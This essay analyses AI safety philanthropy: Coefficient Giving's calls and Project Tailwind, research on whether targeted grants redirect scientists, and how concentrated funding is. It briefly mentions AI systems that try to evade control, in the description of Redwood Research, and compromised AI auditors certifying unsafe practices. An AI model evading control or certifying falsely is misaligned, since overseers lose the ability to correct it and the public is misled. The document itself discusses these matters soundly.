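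The author also wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, while Coefficient Giving wanted new staff largely to plan and create organisations, which takes more time and knowledge. This is a better answer to the commenter's dilemma, because someone can be good at choosing among applicants after a month's work without knowing which organisation is missing. It doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't also hire temporary evaluators for the simpler grants. A reader suggested telling the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. If grantees agreed, that would help other donors a lot, with little extra work.

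Coefficient Giving did speed up its own decisions. By September, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, was setting up an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, and staff approved $10 million for it 12 days after a first conversation. Under the governance call, they had allowed themselves up to three weeks just to answer the first form. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* (2026) reports that Tsimerman hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and have up to 100 by September 2027. A famous founder is an easy case for a quick decision, though, and Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether he or a grantmaker first suggested the institute.

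### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving returned to using a public call, this time to find founders. The Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, which lists jobs and grants, shows it as "Request for Proposals: Project Tailwind", near a "Request for Founders" and an entrepreneur-in-residence position at GovAI, so others were also looking for people to start projects.

Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* makes the case for new institutions by comparing AI with other industries. Aviation has incident investigators, medicine has regulators of drug trials, and finance has independent auditors. The document argues that AI had nothing like this until recently and needs people to found such institutions. Coefficient Giving looked for founders through talent scouts, direct approaches, pitch days and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder. It was especially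 interested in employees of the leading AI companies.

Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* explains that each idea on Tailwind's list had the endorsement of a grantmaker who had thought about the problem and wanted to fund a solution. If one grantmaker's support is enough, the list can include ideas that their colleagues doubt, so it may be more varied than one a committee would have agreed on. Staff warned that the list was far from complete and that some ideas already had people working on them. They invited existing teams to apply too.

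The money comes in three sizes, as staff explain in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | Develop the idea and build a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2–20 million | Launch an organisation and expand it over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Set up an organisation with an exceptional team, or expand one with a strong record |

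A founder whose idea is going well can ask for the next stage after three months. Lind, the network engineer, could spend a pre-seed grant finding out whether any router manufacturer would work with him. Staff recommend using this period to talk to people already working on the problem, and accept that a founder may decide to start a team inside an existing organisation instead. This is a useful check, because the founder can learn at modest cost that the new organisation shouldn't exist.

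Promising candidates write a proposal and then have a short meeting with staff, who aim to decide quickly. Especially strong candidates can go straight to the meeting. Unlike the staff who ran the governance call, Tailwind's staff don't expect to answer every submission. They automatically filter out ideas that don't directly concern catastrophic risk, as well as submissions that their software identifies as AI-written. They would probably have filtered out Pryce's original study of hiring software without replying.

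Coefficient Giving's staff also help train potential founders. MATS's page for prospective fellows, *Coefficient Giving*, lists members of the funder's technical safety team as mentors, including two in "Founding and Field-Building". Fellows they teach to start organisations will also learn what the funder thinks is missing.

### Ideas the funder doesn't have

When a task is clear and nobody has applied to do it, looking for a founder is better than waiting for one. If a good application for treaty-verification technology has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, the chance of getting one within three years is only 27%. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years can't reasonably depend on such an application arriving in time.

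The disadvantage is that grantmakers can only recruit founders for gaps they have noticed. An open call brings in people who have noticed other gaps, and even a bad application on an unfamiliar subject can alert staff to it. Tailwind keeps some of this benefit, because staff say they want founders with better ideas than their own. But applicants have good reason to choose an idea that a grantmaker has publicly endorsed over one that nobody at the funder has mentioned. The first grants will be better evidence of the funder's openness than what staff say.

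The grantmakers may also have similar blind spots. To show that the jobs didn't always require long experience, the May 2026 post named four staff members who were hired early in their careers. A reader replied that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. They don't necessarily think alike, but few people who will first encounter AI in a factory or a welfare office are likely to help such a team list what is missing.

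A funder's mistakes about what work is missing do more harm when it recruits founders. A useless subject in an open call may attract no applicants, but a capable person recruited to work on it gives up a job and spends years on it. Some of the projects could also be dangerous. Hazell warned that his AI auditors would need access to companies' internal systems, and that an attacker who compromised an auditor could make it certify unsafe practices or introduce security weaknesses. He thought security staff might refuse outright to give that access. He said the idea needed more exploration, but a founder who already has a seed grant and twenty employees will find it hard to conclude that the product is too dangerous to sell.

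A funder can pay for project ideas separately from recruiting people to carry them out. In early 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered $5,000 for any project idea it liked enough to add to its own list, and gave people about a week to respond. For the price of Tailwind's smallest pre-seed grant, a funder could buy 40 ideas this way and then look for founders. It would still choose which ideas to keep, but would see some that its staff hadn't thought of.

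Others have tried to spread the work of judging proposals. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a platform where any individual or organisation can apply by answering four questions, and donors choose which evaluators to follow. The platform uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure. Its first round, in which Mowshowitz was an evaluator, was expected to give about $20 million. *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure* (2026) proposes that experienced reviewers publish their favourite projects and their reasons, so that a new donor could quickly find 15 good ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456* (2026) asks experts how much they value about 80 achievements in AI safety, as a step towards modelling parts of grantmaking and perhaps one day automating them.

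All three could relieve the shortage of people who can assess a proposal, and the two platforms might bring in ideas that Coefficient Giving's staff would not have had. None of them would have found Lind, who didn't know there was anything to propose. Nadia Brandt, the scholar of liability for AI disasters, does know what she wants to study and could have applied for two assistants through the governance call. Tailwind offers her money to found an organisation or start a team in an existing one, but she may only want to write about liability.

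## Evidence on how far money changes what researchers study

A funder that wants Nadia Brandt to study something other than liability would have to pay her enough to change direction. Nobody appears to have measured how much money that takes in AI governance. The best measurement comes from medicine, where *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists respond to targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

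### The price of a new direction

Scientists often apply to the NIH for ordinary grants on topics they choose themselves. In a targeted call, the NIH instead sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Scientists can ignore the call and still apply for an ordinary grant, so comparing those who enter with those who don't shows what they will give up for a chance at the money.

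Myers estimated how far each scientist would have to move by comparing the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications. He used the method behind the National Library of Medicine's search for related articles, which weights each topic in a document, multiplies the two documents' weights for every topic they share, and adds up the results. A topic's weight rises when the document uses it often and falls when it is common across all documents, in inverse proportion to the square root of its overall frequency. Because both documents' weights are adjusted this way, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, other things being equal. Two papers on Zika are therefore much closer than two papers that only mention vaccines.

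Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an unusually close next project. A DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as far away as the average scientist's next project, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses would be further still. These three projects are spaced one standard deviation apart on his scale. Most outsiders would see them all as the same kind of work.

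Myers paired the calls with the scientists who might have entered them, which gave 20.2 million pairs. On average, a scientist entered about one call in 1,800. He assumed that scientists enter when the funding they expect is worth the effort of applying and adjusting their work. If that is right, the way entry varies with a call's size and its similarity to a scientist's past work shows how much more funding she would need to enter a less similar call.

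A larger call attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning, so scientists have to guess how many others will enter. Myers estimated the competition they expected by predicting each scientist's chance of entering from the features of the call and how similar their research was to it, then adding up the chances of all the potential rivals. In one version of the analysis, accounting for expected competition raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

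Even so, similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that scientists would need four times the expected funding to pursue a project one standard deviation less similar to their own work.

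Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A scientist with a 20% chance of a $1 million grant has expected funding of $200,000. A funder could quadruple that by offering $4 million at the same odds, or by keeping the grant at $1 million and raising her chance of winning to 80%. A call with few applicants can therefore attract scientists without offering especially large grants.

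Myers has also estimated the cost in dollars. The abstract of a draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), equates the fourfold increase with an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change in her work, much more than any common type of NIH grant provides. The published article's abstract gives no dollar figure and states only that a small change requires substantial funding.

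Myers's $4 million estimate probably describes a typical scientist, while the scientists who actually change direction are those who find it easy or already wanted to. That would explain why he also reports that changes of 30% are common, even though the NIH pays far less than his estimate. His grant figures support this interpretation, since targeted grants were only about 9% larger in their first year than open grants in the same research area, or 22% larger once he allowed for differences between scientists.

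There are good reasons not to apply these prices directly to AI governance. Biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000 apiece, while a legal scholar mostly needs time. The NIH scientists could also apply to a very large open competition instead. A governance researcher whose subject interests no funder may have no comparable alternative, and would probably change direction for less money. NIH staff also told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in what they funded. If scientists had avoided those subjects because they found them dull or unpromising, part of the price compensated them for that rather than for changing direction.

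But the finding that calls mostly attract people who already work on related topics doesn't depend on the cost of equipment. It would help explain why Coefficient Giving's staff received more applications than they could handle but few good ones for the gaps they most wanted to fill.

Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. He was surprised that almost no major science funder pays scientists specifically to change subject, rather than to produce results in the new one. Longview's offer to buy academics out of their teaching so they could redirect their research comes close to the kind of support he had in mind.

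### What happens when the grant ends

A funder may get a few years of work on its subject without permanently changing what researchers study. Myers tested this by comparing researchers who had submitted equally good proposals to targeted calls but had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's objectives. Both differences faded after four to five years.

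Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched recipients whose funder had set the grant's aims to similar recipients who had proposed their own. The first group changed their research interests more, but after the grants ended, both groups tended to drift back towards their earlier topics.

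In Norway and Switzerland it is hard to see even a temporary effect. Researchers at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) compared targeted programmes with open ones and found no clear evidence that targeted money produced larger or more sudden changes of topic. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* also reports that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a distinctive focus, but that the recipients' publications as a whole changed less. A funder that looks only at papers acknowledging its grants will therefore overestimate its influence.

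The most surprising result comes from *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), which compares applicants to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent non-profit, with scientists in the same fields who could have applied but didn't. The foundation gave Mancuso and Broström the records of 21 calls from 2011 to 2018, covering 1,234 applications, 152 of them successful. They scored how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call in each of the five years before and after it. An earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), describes the design most fully.

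Applicants' research moved towards the call's topic by about 12% of a standard deviation more than that of matched scientists who hadn't applied. Winners and rejected applicants moved almost equally far, and the small difference between them could easily have been chance. Winners didn't publish significantly more papers than the others, so the lack of a difference can't be explained by extra papers on other subjects diluting those on the call's topic. Early-career winners, especially men, tended to move away from the topic compared with rejected applicants.

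Mancuso and Broström think that writing the application may be what changes people's work. Applicants develop an idea and meet collaborators, then find other money for the project or do a cheaper version. If so, a funder influences research mostly through how it words and publicizes the call. The invented scholar Helen Pryce spent three weeks turning a study of hiring software into a study of AI auditors. If Open Philanthropy had rejected her, she would still have had the new plan and might have published part of it.

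Another explanation is that people apply to a call because they are already moving towards its subject. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants to others with similar publications over the previous five years, but a scientist's plans can change long before her publications do. They say in the 2026 article that they haven't definitively separated the two explanations. The effect is also small. Under either explanation, the grant itself did little to change anyone's direction.

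This conflicts with Myers, who found that winning a targeted grant made a difference for a few years. The Swedish calls were mostly in engineering and the physical sciences, while those Myers studied were in medicine, and the two studies measured similarity differently. The Swedish foundation also may not have held winners closely to their proposals. None of these four studies shows targeted grants permanently changing a typical recipient's research direction. All four concern scientists, so scholars of law or international relations may behave differently.

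Money can also affect research without changing its subject. In a survey experiment reported in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American academics how a hypothetical grant would influence their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks. Longer grants and larger grants each made academics less concerned with speed. A first grant under the 2024 governance call usually lasted one or two years, so it may have favoured quick, safe projects whatever subject the applicant chose.

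### Which came first in AI governance

If a funder's call had created a subject, the papers on it would have come after the call. Open Philanthropy's 2024 governance call named two subjects with histories short enough to check. These are compute governance, which means influencing AI by controlling the chips and data centres it needs, and conditional safety commitments, the company promises that Coefficient Giving calls "if-then commitments".

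Tim Hwang published an early paper on compute governance, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2018. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET, the Georgetown research centre, in 2019. Saif Khan's work on the semiconductor supply chain appeared in 2020, and Muehlhauser soon included it in a list of research he had found helpful. He listed work regardless of any connection to Open Philanthropy, and wrote that he hoped to fund more like it. The 2024 call and Jaan Tallinn's round on flexible chip controls came four years later.

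CSET had its money before Khan's papers came out, and Open Philanthropy's public praise came afterwards. This order of events doesn't show who chose the subject. Open Philanthropy might have asked for research on chips, or CSET's staff might have used the freedom of a large grant to choose it themselves. The US government also began restricting technology sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, which gave any security think tank a reason to study chips.

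Conditional commitments developed much faster. Karnofsky described one in 2023, when he offered to pay for case studies of other industries. In September of that year Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first prominent policy of this kind from an AI company. Open Philanthropy's call followed in July 2024. Among the grants publicly linked to the call, the earliest to deal with frontier AI companies went to the Carnegie Endowment in April 2025, and the grant's public description doesn't mention conditional commitments.

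| | Compute governance | Conditional safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Early work | Hwang's paper, 2018; Khan's research, 2020 | Karnofsky's description and Anthropic's policy, both 2023 |
| Early money | Open Philanthropy's support for CSET, from 2019 | Karnofsky's payments for case studies, offered in 2023 |
| Early statement by a funder's staff | Muehlhauser, 2020 | Karnofsky, 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy's governance call | 2024 | 2024 |

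With conditional commitments, Karnofsky was behind an early version of the idea, the funder's statement and the money, so it makes little sense to ask which came first. Someone who took up the subject in 2024 might have found his reasoning convincing or hoped for a grant. She might also have noticed that a leading AI company had adopted such a policy without needing a grant, which gave researchers something real to evaluate.

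Both subjects predate the 2024 call, so it can't have created them, though the money may have made them grow. Comparing them with similar subjects that no funder had named would help to measure its effect, but events in this field affect all the subjects at once. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, for example, gave researchers a reason to turn to AI with or without a grant. Naming a question isn't enough by itself to get it studied, judging by how few people tried to answer the ones on Karnofsky's 2022 list.

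### What a grants database leaves out

A hypothetical funder supports 20 projects on conditional commitments at $300,000 each. Twelve would have happened anyway with money from elsewhere. Of the other eight, five are by researchers who changed topic to get the grant, and three are by newcomers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. The funder can truthfully report spending $300,000 per project, but it spent $750,000 for each project that would not have happened without its grants.

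The other 12 grants may still have added research. If each let a team do 50% more work, together they added as much research as six new projects. This effect is an example of selection, as when Brandt uses a grant to hire two assistants.

The eight moved projects may not be a lasting gain. In the American and British studies, many scientists returned to their old subjects after the grant. If four of the five researchers who changed topic do the same, only four of the eight projects will have changed someone's direction permanently, even if all three newcomers stay.

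A public grants database would not show any of this. An entry usually gives the recipient, the amount, the date and a short description of the purpose. All 20 projects would be listed as work on conditional commitments, whether all of them or none would have happened anyway. To know what the money changed, you have to know what the recipients would have done without it, which even they never found out.

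A researcher's earlier publications offer a little evidence of whether a grant changed what she studies. If she had already written about safety commitments for five years, she probably didn't take up the subject for the grant, though she might have left it without the money. But if she changed topics, her publications can't show whether she did so for the money or because the funder convinced her that the new topic was important.

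The database also omits applicants who were turned down. Suppose the same funder rejected 80 other people, eight of whom would have stayed with their old subjects if they had never seen the call. If those eight pursue their new plans anyway, as the Swedish results suggest can happen, the call has moved as many people without funding as it moved with $6 million in grants. Anyone judging the funder by its list of grants would miss half of the researchers it influenced.

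The same list can also exaggerate a funder's influence, because it includes the 12 projects that researchers already wanted to do. So it isn't clear whether a grants database overstates or understates that influence.

### A study that could settle it

A better method would be to compare applicants who only just got a grant with applicants who only just missed one. Someone with a score of 71 where the line is 70 is probably much like someone with a score of 69. If the two groups later study different things, the grant is the likeliest reason. For AI governance, such a study could work like this:

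1. Before deciding, staff give every full proposal a score. Applicants say on the form what they would work on over the next three years if they didn't get the grant, and researchers outside the funder keep the answers so that nobody writes them to please the staff.
2. Readers who don't know who won compare each applicant's publications with the call, for five years before it and at least seven years after. This covers the grant itself and the period in which the NIH winners' difference faded.
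3. The researchers compare people just above and just below the line. If the funded ones do more work on the call's subject, the money moved them.
4. They also follow similar scholars who never applied. Otherwise they would miss any influence that the call had on winners and losers alike.
5. They check what everyone is studying after the payments stop. Funded researchers who go back to their old subjects were probably induced to change. Rejected applicants who had planned to stay with an old subject but moved to the call's were probably persuaded, or at least influenced by the application.

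Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind for AI governance. Outsiders couldn't do one on their own, because the rejected applications are private.

It would also be harder than in medicine. Open Philanthropy's staff judged each proposal as a whole, as it came in. They had no target number of grants and planned to fund everything that met their standard, so there may be no ranked list with a cutoff. Rejected applicants can get money from other funders, which would make the grant's effect look smaller than it was. The staff member who investigates a proposal may also change it, so the funded project may differ from the one that was scored.

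There are also few applicants to study. Suppose that after seven years 50% of the funded applicants are working on the call's subject, against 30% of those who narrowly missed funding. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 21 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 150 in each group, the margin would be about 11 points and the result would be fairly convincing. Only three grants are publicly linked to the 2024 governance call, while *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* draws on more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes. Several AI governance funders would probably have to combine their records to get a large enough sample.

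Coefficient Giving might already have the data for a rougher test. Its staff announced a higher bar for the governance call in October 2024, so some people who applied in September may have won grants with proposals no better than ones that failed in November. A comparison of the two groups would have to account for applicants the announcement may have put off.

A lottery would give cleaner evidence. Staff could set aside the proposals they found hardest to rank, fund half of them at random and follow all the applicants. They would lose little, since they couldn't tell which of those proposals were better anyway. Coefficient Giving would still have to let researchers see the applications it rejected, as the Swedish foundation did.

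## Whether a few funders should choose the questions

Researchers could learn a great deal from Coefficient Giving's rejected applications, because no other funder in the field spends nearly as much. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (mostly training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

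### How concentrated the money is

Those totals don't show how much goes to governance research. Technical safety research received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If those sums are part of the totals, spending on everything else grew from $122 million to $194 million. In his 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, put Open Philanthropy's governance spending at more than $100 million a year, but he didn't explain how he got the figure.

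Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, allows a comparison with other funders. It covers AI safety as a whole.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
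| Astralis Foundation | — | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | $32 million | $138 million |

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money is about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. These percentages are rough because many entries are Manifund's best guesses and some money appears under two funders. Coefficient Giving's 2025 total of $409 million comes from a public database of grants and includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving itself reported would make its 2025 share 69%.

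Single grants have also become very large. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is slightly more than all the other funders in the table combined gave in 2025. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. None of the three is mainly a governance institute, although Muehlhauser was one of the two people who recommended the Epoch grant.

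A new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, accounts for a little under half of the expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share. Without the foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the share in 2026 would be 62%. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly interested donors. Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donors, though its staff don't know when the money will come or how much to expect.

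### When the largest funder is wrong

A funder that provides more than half of a field's money can leave a subject short of support just by overlooking it. Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged this in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) and wrote that new donors could correct their blind spots. For example, they had been slow to act on the view that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile, and in 2025 they were still catching up.

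They were glad that another funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting such work. That fund has about one full-time staff member and has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. Manifund estimates that the fund gave $15 million in 2025, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety that year. A small funder can keep a neglected subject going until a larger one notices it, but it can't pay for as much work.

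More funders would help most if they made their judgments independently. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of overlooking a good subject. With three independent funders, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If all three rely on the same adviser, that chance is still close to 30%.

The closure of the Center for AI Policy shows how hard it is to tell which of these situations the field is in. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund all turned down its requests for money, and it stopped work in 2025. Five separate assessments may have found the group weak. But one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, who said he was no Washington insider himself, told Green-Lowe that he was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe also believes that funders gave far too much weight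 to one of the group's founders losing interest in it. He has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, and outsiders can't check it because the funders' assessments are private.

Coefficient Giving's staff reply that a refusal doesn't mean a project is bad. They wrote in September 2026 that they would keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on their most important bets. They also sometimes find outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support. This is a fair defence of the staff, but it does little for the applicant, and it supports the case for more funders. The staff told prospective donors in 2025 that they could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. They were asking for money, but if they were even roughly right, some of the best work in the field lacked funding because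 one donor didn't want to pay for it.

Smaller donors can have influence out of proportion to their budgets. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees want less than half of their funding to come from Good Ventures. If such a grantee has reached its limit, each dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures, so the smaller donor affects the use of about two dollars for each one it gives. This works only for organisations that Good Ventures already wants to support.

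Mistakes can also spread when a funder designs the projects itself. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warned in his 2025 letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's vision. He thinks the older approach of funding any project that would do enough good per dollar, whatever its strategy, made staff more open to what grantees knew. He also wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems and create missing organisations, and he admits that these aims conflict.

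Some strategic thinking has recently moved outside the funder. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had written several of Open Philanthropy's long reports on AI, all left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them but thought it a good sign that research organisations such as Forethought and METR could now host such work. Researchers outside the funder may find it easier to say that its strategy is wrong, although Coefficient Giving also pays for some of their work.

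### Whether funders and researchers think alike

Green-Lowe checked the online profiles of the AI safety grantmakers at the same five funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Almost all their experience came from effective altruism. He did find one person at Longview who had spent a decade making nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, but that person didn't work on AI safety.

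Green-Lowe thinks that people with such similar careers, judging applications without formal scores, will tend to favour whatever feels familiar. He proposes a written scoring system like the ones he used when helping about 30 counties distribute money for homeless services. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. One grantmaker objected that advocates scored on their meetings with Congress would arrange hundreds of useless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the meetings' quality, and could overrule the total if it explained why.

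Scores would help applicants see why they had failed and argue with the funder's priorities, but they wouldn't make those priorities more varied, since the same people would decide what earned points. A researcher who studies bias in hiring software would still get no points for it under a system designed to prioritize catastrophic risks.

New funds don't always bring new judges either. Lightcone Commons, the platform that began taking applications in 2026, had confirmed 15 evaluators by November. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, has also been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and another, Lowe Lundin, heads the Transformative AI Fund, which is listed separately in Manifund's table. Donors overlap too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies Good Ventures, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

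But a rich donor can also let other people choose. The fund's recommenders, not Coefficient Giving's staff, decided where that $29 million should go. The organisers had expected the track on freedom to direct $2–4 million, but it directed $31 million and became the largest in the round. Lightcone Commons' evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has sharply criticized Open Philanthropy's past forecasts, so belonging to the same small community doesn't guarantee agreement.

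The best evidence against a single shared outlook comes from an older source, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, in which Muehlhauser noted that most of his early grants went to people who, as far as he knew, weren't longtermists. Staff also later expected many strong applicants to the 2024 call to disagree with them. Open Philanthropy evidently didn't require grantees to share its philosophy. But there were very few longtermists to fund at the time Muehlhauser was describing, and he was writing about what grantees believed rather than who chose their questions. A chip specialist who isn't a longtermist can still work on a question that a longtermist chose.

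Political fit can also limit who gets funded. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in 2025 that some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy might not suit Good Ventures, and they offered to help other donors support them. Conservatives who hear that the largest donor is unlikely to fund them may never apply. Staff would then receive few good applications from conservatives and might conclude that few conservatives were interested.

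### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe's main complaint was that the field pays too many people to study AI policy and too few to promote it. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn to count people working on AI governance in the United States, sorting them by job title and dividing the time of managers and support staff. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate, a ratio he usually rounded down to three.

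He didn't publish the list of names, so nobody can check individual cases, but some of his choices are easy to test. He left out the ten people at his own organisation because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. Counting the 22 people he left out at Epoch AI as researchers instead raises it to 4.0. Either way, researchers clearly outnumber advocates on his definitions. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* has since applied the figure more broadly, to "US AI safety", although Green-Lowe excluded everyone working on technical alignment.

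He argued that the ratio is backwards because research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. If two people are building houses, one of them shouldn't spend all day surveying the land. A simple model makes the claim precise. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose that the total effect is:

A × Rᵇ

Here b measures how strongly research improves each advocate's work. If the total number of people is fixed, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is b. If doubling the research doubles each advocate's effectiveness, b is 1 and the field should have equal numbers of each. Three researchers per advocate would be right only if doubling the research made each advocate eight times as effective, which is hard to believe.

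The model assumes, however, that everyone is promoting something good. If a licensing law would be harmful, more advocates would make things worse, and the most valuable researcher might be the one who persuades them to stop. Muehlhauser funded research first because of this problem. Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 it was no longer reasonable to doubt the best policies, such as making developers get a second opinion before they release their largest models. He estimated that strict rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. If they had even a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

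That calculation leaves out the chance that the rules cause a disaster. If the rules were also 0.1% likely to cause one, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead, the expected benefit would disappear and the cost would remain. Green-Lowe thought the rules were unlikely to backfire this way, partly because he didn't believe AI companies' threats to move abroad. So the disagreement is more about how sure a funder can be that the policies would help than about the value of advocacy.

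His list of eleven "orphaned" policies is harder to answer. These are ideas that researchers had proposed but nobody, as far as he knew, had worked out in enough detail to use. One is a promise from the government not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for agreeing on safety standards. Researchers suggested it in 2021, and four years later Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted the letter for an official to sign. Another general study of antitrust and AI would add little. A lawyer could write the letter in a few weeks, and an advocate could then take it to the Justice Department.

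In a letter that Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy explained why it refused to fund the Center for AI Policy. Staff praised the center's policy thinking but doubted its political skills. They also said they had an "especially high bar" for groups of its legal type, which may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. They wrote that money for such groups was scarce, partly because of the tax treatment and partly because lobbying is more sensitive. Some of the imbalance may therefore come from tax law and cautious donors rather than grantmakers' preference for papers. Green-Lowe counted jobs, not grants, so his count can't be used to separate these causes.

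Advocates also disagree about whom they should reach. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* repeats Green-Lowe's estimate that the average congressional staffer may have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which is a reason to hire people who know those staffers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a recent turn towards protests, hunger strikes and other public campaigns, after years in which experts mostly spoke to other insiders. Funders influence this choice too. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds doesn't want to recommend funding work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Many people would support that rule, but whoever applies it must decide when an angry campaign goes too far.

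### Private money in public decisions

Once funders pay for advocacy as well as research, their choices affect people who have never applied for a grant. Good Ventures also helps pay for the Horizon fellowship, which places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. The fellows may give excellent advice, and Congress badly needs people who understand AI. But voters who can remove a senator have no such power over a donor who helps pay the senator's adviser.

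Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognizably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy from European ones, so they usually advise donors separately instead of pooling their money in one fund. But if those donors all rely on Coefficient Giving's advice, their funding will look more varied to the public than it is. In 2025 its staff advised more than 20 donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Across all causes, it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures.

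The public also can't see all the grants. Coefficient Giving announced the Resolution grant in July and the grants to Redwood and the mathematicians' institute in September, but its database didn't include them in November 2026. Delay may explain this, since staff had described all three elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants.

Most researchers also can't ask for money when they want to. The five funders with the largest expected budgets for 2026 account for 89% of the expected money in Manifund's table, and at the start of November none of them had an open call for governance research. Coefficient Giving was looking for founders and for people to run training programmes and events. The OpenAI Foundation had no way to apply for AI safety funding. Longview had no open call, Astralis didn't take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic didn't answer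 most of those it received. Nadia Brandt, the invented liability scholar, would have had to try a smaller funder, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Manifund, or hope that a grantmaker had heard of her.

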